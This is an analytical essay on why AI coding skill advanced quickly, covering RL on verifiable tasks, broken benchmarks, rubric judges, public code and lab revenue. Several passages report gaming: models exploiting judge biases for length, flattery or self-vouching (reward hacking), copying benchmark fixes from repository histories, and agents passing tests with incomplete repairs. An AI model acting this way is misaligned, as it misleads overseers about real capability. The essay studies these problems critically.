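RL seems to help most when a model already comes close to solving a task. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after RL on long programming tasks. Before RL, the model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. After RL, the model succeeded on some of these tasks, and the median number of steps per task fell from 150 to 98. It also tested its work against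 what the task required instead of against the code it had written. A pass-or-fail reward treats an 86% solution as a complete failure, which gives the model a strong incentive to finish the job.

### When the tests are wrong

This depends on the tests being right, which SWE-bench Verified was meant to ensure. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why progress had slowed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries.

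They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair needn't have. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so the tests crashed on correct repairs that used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In the SymPy task about the missing root, for example, the original programmers had repaired three faults at once, and the tests cover all three. The description given to the model covers only one, so models often fixed that fault correctly but still failed the tests.

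These flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If they were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached. Some models solved some of them anyway, because their training had included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

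OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a human making the final judgment, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an independent audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's figures, which also include tasks whose tests were too lenient.

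If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so models scoring 80% must be passing some of the broken ones. Lenient tests and copying each explain part of this. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

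The same faults do damage in training, where laboratories use similar tasks. A test that is too strict penalises correct repairs and rewards lucky guesses at a programmer's naming habits, while a lenient test rewards incomplete work. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a model can learn a bad habit from a consistent fault. Running a test costs almost nothing, but establishing that the test was right took OpenAI six engineers per problem.

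### What a passing test leaves out

A correct test suite can still leave much of what programmers value unmeasured. The most obvious omission is maintainability, or how easily others can change the code later, because its effects appear long after the tests have run.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tested agents on successive changes to the same project. In one case, the project's developers and an agent each made an early repair that passed its own tests and those of the next task. A later task asked for a small extension to how the program handles weekday ranges. An agent working on the developers' code succeeded, but one working on the earlier agent's code failed 8 of 10 tests because that agent's repair had fixed the visible symptom and left a wider problem in place. In a similar case in *SWE-Milestone* (2026), an agent deleted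 an interface that the specification required, and the tests passed only because a fallback elsewhere in the program happened to catch an error.

Individual cases like these don't show how common the problem is. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) counted something related in repairs meant to make programs faster, all written by agents and accepted by the projects. Of 30 such repairs, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 sets of tests that came with repairs, 17 also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown whether the repair worked.

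*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), however, compared changes that agents and people made to improve performance, and found no significant difference in the length of the code, the number of functions or the average number of branches per function. About 40% of the agents' changes made the code more complex, compared with 42% of people's, although the agents produced more extreme cases. These measures are crude, and code can score well on all of them and still be hard to work with, but the results make it unlikely that agents' code is generally much worse than people's.

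A lab could in principle test for maintainability, for example by having agents build on a repair and scoring it by how well their changes go. But each score would take far longer to produce and depend partly on luck in the later attempts, so maintainability would lack the quick, reliable checks that made coding easy to train.

### Checking work that has no tests

Most professional work is in this position from the start, so developers have looked for substitutes for tests. The most common is a rubric. In the usual method, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains, an AI judge decides which of the criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share:

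R = Σₖ wₖcₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and cₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rubric for a legal memo gives 3 points for citing the right statute, 2 for stating the deadline and 1 for brevity. A long memo that gets the law and the deadline right scores 5/6, or 0.83. A rubric is quick, can grade many answers at once and even provides the graded score that most coding tests lack. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its use in training for medicine, science, the humanities and work by agents.

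The weak point is bias in the judge's score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise. The noise averages out over many attempts, but the bias doesn't, and the policy gradient pushes the model towards whatever raises the score. If a judge gives higher scores to long answers, flattery or answers that vouch for their own correctness, the model learns to produce them. This is reward hacking, and the longer training continues, the more of the gain in score can come from the bias.

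DeepSeek trained for longer with rewards it could check than with rewards from a preference model. R1-Zero trained on checkable tasks for 10,400 steps. In the last RL stage for R1, DeepSeek used the preference model's rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It also left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because it had no easy way to tell whether a proof was correct.

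Developers are trying to make judges harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria from the rubric each time, using the same reduced list for every attempt at a task to keep the comparison fair. Because the criteria change unpredictably, the model can't rely on a fixed template. The researchers measure cheating by having a stronger judge grade the same answers and checking whether the two scores diverge, a method that works only to the extent that the stronger judge is right.

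In software, researchers can check the judges by comparing their verdicts with the results of real tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to read a coding agent's work and predict whether it would pass. The model agreed with the tests in 78% of 43,445 cases, but always giving the more common verdict would have been right 66% of the time, and the model recognised only 64% of the cases with the rarer verdict. Some of the disagreements may come from faulty tests, but a reward that is wrong about a fifth of the time gives an agent trained on it plenty of room to exploit its errors.

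Writing and running a test checks code more reliably than reading it. *ExecCritic* counted a generated test as valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one, a standard that most of the tests in *Merged, Not Measured* would have failed. After RL, the model's tests met this standard 62.2% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. The training needed bugs with known fixes, so the check still depended on earlier human work.

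For reports and spreadsheets, the closest equivalent is an agent that investigates. Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt each task ten times, then had the same model check the attempts without an answer key or rubric. One checker consulted the source files to settle claims on which the attempts disagreed. Another looked for errors in claims that all ten attempts shared. In the paper's example, two attempts at a report give a company's revenue as $100 million and a third gives $120 million. The first checker finds that the 120 million figure comes from the final accounts and the 100 million figure from a draft. The second finds that the currency should be euros.

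The second checker was necessary. When Claude Opus 4.8 attempted tasks in banking, consulting and law, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Voting treats agreement as a sign of truth, so it helped only a little. The full method raised average scores across five benchmarks by 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A checker with the same access to the files but without the instructions and written checking procedures got about half the gain from choosing among the attempts.

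Authoritative feedback can improve results by much more than six points. Ficek and colleagues let their small model submit ten programs per problem, receive the contest's official score for each part, and revise, for five rounds. Its score on the 2025 olympiad rose from 291 out of 600 with a single attempt to 468, a gain of about 30 percentage points. A larger version of the system scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems, above the best human contestant's 498.27, in an unofficial run that the organisers did not supervise. The comparison with office work is loose, because the programming system generated up to 200 candidates per round and started from a different level. But it could see from the official scores exactly which parts of a problem remained unsolved, while a checker reading a consulting report has to work out for itself which parts still need work.

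## What public code contributes

Much of the programming skill that reinforcement learning (RL) builds on comes from published code. AI developers use this code in pretraining, and they also turn whole projects, with their bug reports, fixes and tests, into RL tasks. Because of this second use, the public-code and verification explanations for AI's lead in coding overlap.

### Code as pretraining text

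The BigCode research collaboration assembled The Stack, the largest open collection of code for training models. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, the first version held 3.1 terabytes in 358 programming languages, all from GitHub projects whose licences allow redistribution. BigCode gathered 67.5 terabytes for the second version, mainly from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that cleaning and filtering reduced this to about 3 terabytes, or just over 900 billion tokens. The second version also includes issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes), so models can learn from how people describe a problem as well as how they solve it.

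A corpus of 900 billion tokens would be at most 9% of the 10 trillion or more that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may use more code than The Stack contains, or train on the same code several times. Still, if the amount of text alone determined which skills were most advanced, models would probably be further ahead in prose than in code, since there is far more prose.

### Projects as a source of tasks and tests

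A repair on GitHub often comes with everything an RL environment needs. The issue states the task, the repair is a reference answer and the project's tests are the verifier. SWE-bench collected its tasks this way, but few pull requests qualify, because each one has to resolve an issue and meaningfully change the tests. Someone also has to get the right old version of each project running.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the order by getting each project running first and then breaking it in many ways. They chose 128 projects from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages, leaving out any with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks). An AI agent had up to 100 steps to install each project and run its tests. A person then checked the instructions for doing so, which took about seven minutes per project, and confirmed that more than 80% of the tests passed.

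Next, the researchers generated candidate bugs in five ways, ran the tests on each and kept only those that made a passing test fail. A language model then wrote a bug report from the faulty change, one of the failing tests and the test output. The table gives the results, including the cost per usable task, calculated from the cost per candidate.

| Method | Candidates that broke a test | Usable tasks | Cost per usable task |
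|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.7 cents |
| A program makes random edits, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | Almost nothing |
| A program combines several existing bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | Almost nothing |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 11 cents |
| A model undoes a real change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | 16 cents |

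The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360, or less than 3 cents each, and took about 20 hours of one person's time. That price covers bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Writing reports for the rest would have added about $1,000.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of its attempts passed. They then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 5,016 successful attempts, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. In a comparison using a smaller model, training on bugs made by random edits, which are free to produce, led to a score of 8.6%. Training on bugs made by undoing human changes, which are more expensive, led to 9.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on bugs that a model had inserted on request led to 5.7%.

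*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports less benefit from artificial bugs. Training on SWE-smith's tasks gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a set of about 2,400 real tasks. Training on the paper's own large collection of real tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. Real repairs may have an advantage here because the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also consists of real repairs, but the result suggests that making ever more artificial bugs brings diminishing returns.

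Part of what people call an abundance of coding data is an abundance of tests that can verify code. Programmers wrote these tests to protect their own projects and published them with the code. Lawyers also publish a great deal, but court filings don't come with programs that check whether their arguments are right.

The published tests have gaps too. When a model undid a real change, the existing tests detected it only about a third of the time. Some of the other reversals may have been harmless, and some may have been excluded because the researchers discarded any bug that pushed the tests past two minutes. But Yang and colleagues also blame missing tests, so much of what programmers change probably has no automatic check.

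### Code completion before large-scale RL

GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines as a programmer types, as a preview in 2021 and began charging for it in 2022. It ran on OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. The paid version came out about two years before o1 and three before RL from verifiable rewards became standard. Programmers paid for a model that had learned to code mainly by predicting text, so large-scale RL can't explain how models first became useful for programming.

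Learning from text also makes models good at short exercises. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models, on HumanEval, a set of short function-writing problems with tests. It wrote correct Python 91% of the time, against 97% for the reasoning model o3-mini. The gap was wider on a harder set of problems, where GPT-4o scored 78% and o3-mini 89%.

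Copilot's usefulness doesn't show that AI was already better at coding than at other tasks, though. Completing a few lines is much easier than fixing a bug across a large project, and Copilot's users checked each suggestion before accepting it. Models of that generation could also draft letters and advertisements.

Public code also can't easily explain by itself why progress sped up around 2024, because the amount of code did not suddenly grow, while the amount of RL did. But RL on software tasks relies on public projects and their tests, so existing code may have become more valuable once developers could use it for RL.

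### Languages with little public code

Rare programming languages provide the best natural experiment on what public code contributes. A computer can run a program and check its output as easily in Fortran as in Python, but there is much less public Fortran code to learn from. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second version of The Stack contains about 200 gigabytes of Python and 2 gigabytes each of Fortran and Julia. Ten of the dataset's 619 languages account for over 90% of the data.

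Giagnorio and colleagues compared nine languages in three groups. Gleam and MoonBit are new general-purpose languages that had almost no public code when developers gathered the models' training data. For the other languages, the researchers used MultiPL-E, which translates standard Python exercises and their tests into many languages. They translated the exercises into Gleam and MoonBit themselves and added 227 harder problems in all nine languages. Each model had to write a function from its description, without running any code. The table's last two rows average the study's results across the languages in each group.

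| | Python, Java | R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | Gleam, MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub projects per language, July 2025 | 19 to 22 million | 22,000 to 981,000 | 400 to 2,900 |
| Four models, all problems | 79% | 62% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, hard problems | 68% | 52% | 1% |
| o3-mini, hard problems | 88% | 72% | 1% |

Having much less public code in a language lowers models' scores surprisingly little. Python has about 140 times as many projects as Haskell, yet o3-mini solved 89% of the hard problems in Python and 84% in Haskell. Scores don't closely follow the number of projects. Models did better in Lua than in R, which has nearly twice as many projects, perhaps because Lua looks more like Python.

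Models do very badly in programming languages with almost no public code. Their 9% average for Gleam and MoonBit comes largely from trivial exercises, such as calculating the volume of a cube, where the answer looks the same in many languages. Most of the failures were syntax errors, meaning that the program broke the language's grammar rules.

In the last two rows, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by about 20 points in each of the first two groups but not at all in the third. The skill o3-mini gained from practice didn't help in a language it couldn't write. This fits the idea that data and practice each help more when the other is present, but it is only suggestive, because the models differ in more than RL.

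A little text helps a lot. The researchers collected about 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, a tiny amount next to The Stack, and gave open base models further pretraining on it. Their scores on the hard problems rose from about 1% to nearly 15%. Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers then restored it by arithmetic on the parameters:

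θ_new = θ_language + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the original base model, θ_instruct is the developer's instruction-following version, and θ_language is the base model after training on the new code. The term in brackets is the change from instruction training, which the researchers added to θ_language. Scores on the hard problems then passed 25%, still about half of GPT-4o's score in the middle group.

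Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried RL instead. Their verifier runs a program on test input and compares the output with the right answer, so it works for any language. Adding a language takes a configuration file of four or five lines specifying how to install it and run a program. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on 5,369 contest problems in one language at a time, then tested it on different contest problems.

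| Language | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |

For comparison, Qwen 3 32B, a model eight times larger, scored 22% in Lua, 26% in Julia and 1% in Fortran. Before training, the small model wrote 158 working Fortran programs in about 172,000 attempts at the training problems, a success rate of 0.09%, and that was enough for RL to start. To help it, the researchers added advice about common Fortran mistakes to the training prompts, but they removed the advice for the test.

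RL evidently taught the model something about the programming languages themselves. In a sample of its OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, though an AI model classified the errors. The model still could not solve most contest problems.

Synthetic data has a mixed record. An earlier method, MultiPL-T, had a model write 50 or 100 versions of a program in a rare language and kept only those that passed translated tests. About 30% of the prompts produced a working program. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues estimate that the same approach would cost at least ten times as much on their harder problems. They also trained the small model to imitate 1,987 Fortran solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, which raised its score only from 0% to 3%. Imitation beat RL in NVIDIA's olympiad experiment, where the small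 model had 1.2 million examples from a strong teacher. The Fortran experiment had far fewer examples, and the teacher itself scored only 12%.

The most recent evidence comes from programming languages that were made awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and programs in Shakespeare read like the script of a play. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems that the best models solve every time in Python. In five such languages, the same models never solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of error messages. Some of this gap must reflect how hard the languages are to use. Sharma and Chopra concede that to prove scarce training data is the cause, researchers would have to invent a language and control how much of it a model saw in training.

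Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave the problems to coding agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, averaged 99.7% across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the problems, up from 2.5% with a plain prompt. Weaker agents gained much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

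The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand. This let them use named variables to keep track of details that are easy to lose in a long string of symbols. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Describing the method to weaker agents hardly helped, but giving them working Python helper code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 problems to 64.

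A strong agent with an interpreter can now make up for almost all of the missing text, at least on short problems, partly by drawing on what it learned from a language with plenty of text. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, far more than without tools. All of these experiments use small, self-contained problems, and the lack of text might matter much more for an agent maintaining a large Fortran program.

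### Quantity, quality and coverage

Whether other fields could match coding's data depends on what kind of data they lack. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of shortage. Developers may need more data of the kind they already have (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality) or data on skills that their current data leaves out (coverage).

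Public code is plentiful in mainstream programming languages, and developers can easily improve its quality by using tests to discard code that doesn't work. But it includes almost no Gleam or MoonBit, and repositories mostly preserve finished programs, with much less about how programmers wrote them. Recorded attempts by agents, like those from SWE-smith, help fill in that missing process. Forethought points out that even AI companies, which have abundant coding data, have far less data demonstrating good research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

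Data may also explain much of algorithmic progress, which researchers measure by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of skill. Forethought thinks it "quite plausible that a large fraction" of this gain comes from better data. The training experiments above fit that view, since new tasks produced large gains while the model and training method stayed the same. But several of those gains came from copying a stronger model, which can't explain how the strongest models improve. Forethought also doesn't estimate the fraction.

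Whether coding has improved through better learning methods or better data matters for other skills, because a better method helps everywhere, while a better collection of Python bugs mainly helps with programming. Forethought gives the example of AlphaZero, which used one learning method to master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess would play Go badly. If most progress has come from data, coding's recent gains are weaker evidence of how quickly other skills will improve. Some sceptics go further and take the need for so many expert examples as a sign that current models lack a general ability to learn.

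One reply is that progress through data is still progress. A company can find a skill its models lack, build data for it, train on that data, and repeat the process in one field after another, and AI can do a growing share of the work. Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it exceeds what human experts can produce. But it concedes that data in many areas is already approaching that level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

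When a field has no public record of its work, AI developers can pay experts to produce training data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations. Published spreadsheets usually show only the finished model, so the company was paying for a record of the steps taken to build it.

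## How revenue steers training effort

A laboratory that pays former bankers to record their work must decide which professions to pay for first. According to the demand explanation, it starts with work that customers already buy from it or seem likely to buy. On this account, laboratories focused their training effort on programming because programmers were early and heavy customers.

### From a sale to a better model

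Customers pay AI companies for help with programming. Managers conclude that better programming would bring in more money, so they give that work more computing power, staff, purchased data and RL environments. The next model codes better and sells more, which strengthens the case for investing in coding again.

Only some of this spending favours coding over other skills. Chips that a company rents with revenue from programmers can train a model in biology just as well. Coding's lead grows only if the company uses more of its computing time for programming tasks, or hires people and buys data for programming instead of other skills.

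Customers also supply training data by using a product, so companies lack this source of data for skills that nobody buys. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that Cursor and Windsurf, which sell programming tools, can train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources because they can select good examples from their users' work.

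### What laboratories buy

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that more than 35 companies had started selling RL environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Coding environments were in the highest demand. They believe companies were also buying defunct startups to turn their private code into more environments. If so, public code, though abundant, no longer meets the laboratories' needs.

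A copy of a commercial website, on which an agent can practise tasks such as ordering food, often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a bill of between $4 million and $20 million, though it can reuse them for later models. Coding tasks are easier to mass-produce. An automatic process created SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks from GitHub, by filtering 450,000 pull requests down to the 21,336 that met its conditions. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

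Expert labour costs far more. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers of human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel estimate the revenue of its rival Surge at close to $1 billion a year. These sums cover every profession. Laboratories don't publish how they divide their spending between skills, so the claim that coding gets the most rests on the judgement of analysts such as Kourabi and Patel.

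The largest laboratories buy training environments in different ways. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Code is still central to its purchases, but computer use has been a high priority for some time and biology is growing. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more in total, because it is developing many kinds of product. At Google DeepMind, separate research teams make their own purchases, mostly for coding and computer use, with a particular interest in machine-learning tasks.

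Google earns most of its money from advertising, and OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT, a general assistant. Both still buy coding environments, so current coding sales can't be the only influence on what a laboratory trains its models to do. Google may be buying them because it expects future coding sales or because code is easy to check. Its interest in machine-learning tasks also suggests it wants help with its own research.

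### Anthropic's revenue and coding's share

Anthropic is the best case for studying the effect of revenue, because it concentrated on coding early and has had to publish its accounts. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, on 26 October 2026. Financial Express (2026) reports that the filing shows revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. An amended filing a week later gave third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

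Press accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing don't give coding's share of revenue, but they agree that coding matters a great deal. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits its growth partly to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, a newer product for office tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, without separating the two.

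Older figures, from February 2026, allow a rough estimate of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion and the whole company's at $14 billion, which makes Claude Code about 18% of the total. Coding's share was probably higher, since other companies pay for direct access to Claude and build their own programming tools on it. But some customers use Claude Code for work other than programming, and the mix may have changed considerably since February.

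Even less is public about OpenAI's rival product, Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model behind GitHub Copilot. Daily usage rose tenfold between early August and late October 2026, according to Hindustan Times (2026), but this doesn't show how much revenue grew, because OpenAI may have given much of that usage away or sold it cheaply.

Anthropic's revenue is also an imperfect measure of what ordinary customers want. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, so a few buyers strongly influence what it sees as demand. Hindustan Times names Meta and Microsoft, which both employ many programmers, among the companies that have spent billions on its technology. By Anthropic's own estimate, another 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO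 prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these probably include other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Sales effort also affects revenue. Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution in the first half of 2026, up from 10% a year earlier.

### Whether skill or revenue came first

If revenue made models good at coding, the revenue should have come before the skill. The table sets Anthropic's revenue beside events in AI coding. Some of the quarterly figures come from The Tribune, Hindustan Times and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026). The figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 come from subtracting published quarters from totals for longer periods. The 2024 figure is calculated from Anthropic's statement, reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage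 value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times as high.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Events in AI coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.20 billion | | |
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | 91% | First version of Claude Code |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | Wider release of Claude Code |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | GPT-5, with a METR horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes |
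| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | Claude Code passes $2.5 billion in annualised revenue |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | Claude Mythos Preview exceeds the range METR can measure reliably |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra; use of Codex climbs |

Coding skill came before coding revenue at first. Models could write short programs well enough for GitHub to sell Copilot in 2022, a year before Anthropic's revenue reached $41 million. The length of software tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling since 2019, when no laboratory earned much from coding.

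The sharpest change in the table also follows a better model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and growth rose from 48% to 132% in the next quarter. The company attributes this to cutting the price at the same time, according to The Irish Times (2026). The better model and the lower price probably both contributed. Because the price fell, usage must have grown even faster than revenue, and customers probably would not have increased their usage that much if the model were mediocre at programming.

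The slowdown in Claude's sales growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that sales depend on how a model compares with its rivals. Claude kept improving in absolute terms, but month-to-month growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to an outside analyst's calculation cited by The Irish Times. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Claude was weaker in practice than its competitors. He writes that users disliked several Claude releases but were impressed by GPT-6 Astra.

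There are other explanations for that quarter's figures. Anthropic mentions seasonal effects. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation. Hindustan Times reports that companies have started to limit their engineers' spending on AI and that some tech giants are steering staff towards in-house tools. One quarter's figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

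Money could still have influenced skill, because laboratories can spend in anticipation of sales. Anthropic did so on a large scale. Revenue covered about 11% of its operating costs in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026, calculated from the revenue and operating losses reported by Financial Express. In the first quarter of 2025, when Claude Code appeared, computing power alone cost 251% of sales, or about $940 million. Investors therefore paid for most of the work that made Claude a strong programmer.

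Investors are still betting on future sales. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from 17 November, proposes selling 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. This would raise $56–63 billion before fees, nearly double the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

Investors and managers expected revenue from coding partly because they could see in 2024 that models were already useful to programmers. That early skill owed a lot to public code. They had much less reason to expect quick sales of, say, AI accountancy. Most plausibly, pretraining made models useful to programmers, the prospect of sales drew in money, and the money paid for RL that made the models better at coding, which drew in more money. Money kept this loop going and probably sped it up, but it doesn't explain why the loop started with coding.

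The pace of growth also doesn't show whether revenue drives skill. An 86-fold rise in seven quarters means revenue doubled about every three and a quarter months, close to the four-month doubling that METR reported for software skill. Two quantities that grow exponentially at similar rates will track each other closely whichever one drives the other, or if something else drives both.

### Market size and the difficulty of checking

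Market size alone does not explain why coding came first, so Karpathy's claim that it decides what goes into RL training needs a qualification. The Tribune reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Programmers account for only a small part of that, so if laboratories had gone after the largest market, general office work would have come before coding.

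A sensible laboratory would also consider how much progress its money would buy:

expected return = market size × increase in the chance that the model becomes good enough to sell

Suppose, with invented numbers, that programming is a $300 billion market and that $50 million of training raises the chance of a saleable product by 10 percentage points. The expected return is $30 billion. If office work is a $3 trillion market but the same spending raises the chance by only half a percentage point, the expected return is $15 billion. A laboratory should therefore start with programming, even though the office work market is ten times larger. Code is easy to check, which is one of the main reasons for the higher chance, so part of the effect that people attribute to demand is due to verification.

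This is also the main objection to Karpathy's claim. A dollar spent on a skill that is hard to check buys less progress. If experts charged $50 to score each attempt, having them score as many as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero would have cost $265 million.

Anthropic could hardly have paid that in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the same amount would have been less than 2% of its revenue. As laboratories grow richer, the cost of expert checking becomes a weaker reason to neglect a skill. They already pay professionals in finance, medicine and law to design tasks, write model solutions and specify how to score attempts, often with rubrics. Kourabi and Patel attribute recent gains in making spreadsheets and presentations directly to additional RL training.

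Some skills remain hard to check however much a company spends, though. Hiring more experts won't settle whether a strategy was wise, and a bigger budget won't make an election result arrive sooner, so extra spending on these skills brings smaller gains.

### Evidence that would weaken the explanation

A skill with large sales but slow progress would count against the demand explanation. Writing, law and customer support are candidates because all three have large markets. But progress may be slow either because laboratories spent money on the skill and gained little, or because they didn't try. Karpathy's remark that laboratories have probably left out many checkable tasks makes the second cause possible in almost any case. Only spending figures for each skill would show which cause was at work, and laboratories keep those private.

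AI seems to have improved quickly at mathematics without many buyers for that skill, which also counts against the demand explanation. Kourabi and Patel write that RL of this kind began with mathematics problems, and that the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad benefited from large amounts of mathematical and programming data. Hardly anyone pays for olympiad solutions. Defenders of the demand explanation can reply that laboratories expected mathematical training to improve coding and science, or that a gold medal attracts investors and staff. Both may be true, but if any reason for spending money counts as demand, the explanation no longer predicts anything.

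Computer use is a better test of whether directed spending works, because it was well behind coding in early 2025 and Anthropic and OpenAI have both spent heavily on it. If it catches up quickly, that will be good evidence that it does, at least where a machine can check the result. Checking is easy on a copy of a website, where a program can look up whether the agent placed the right order.

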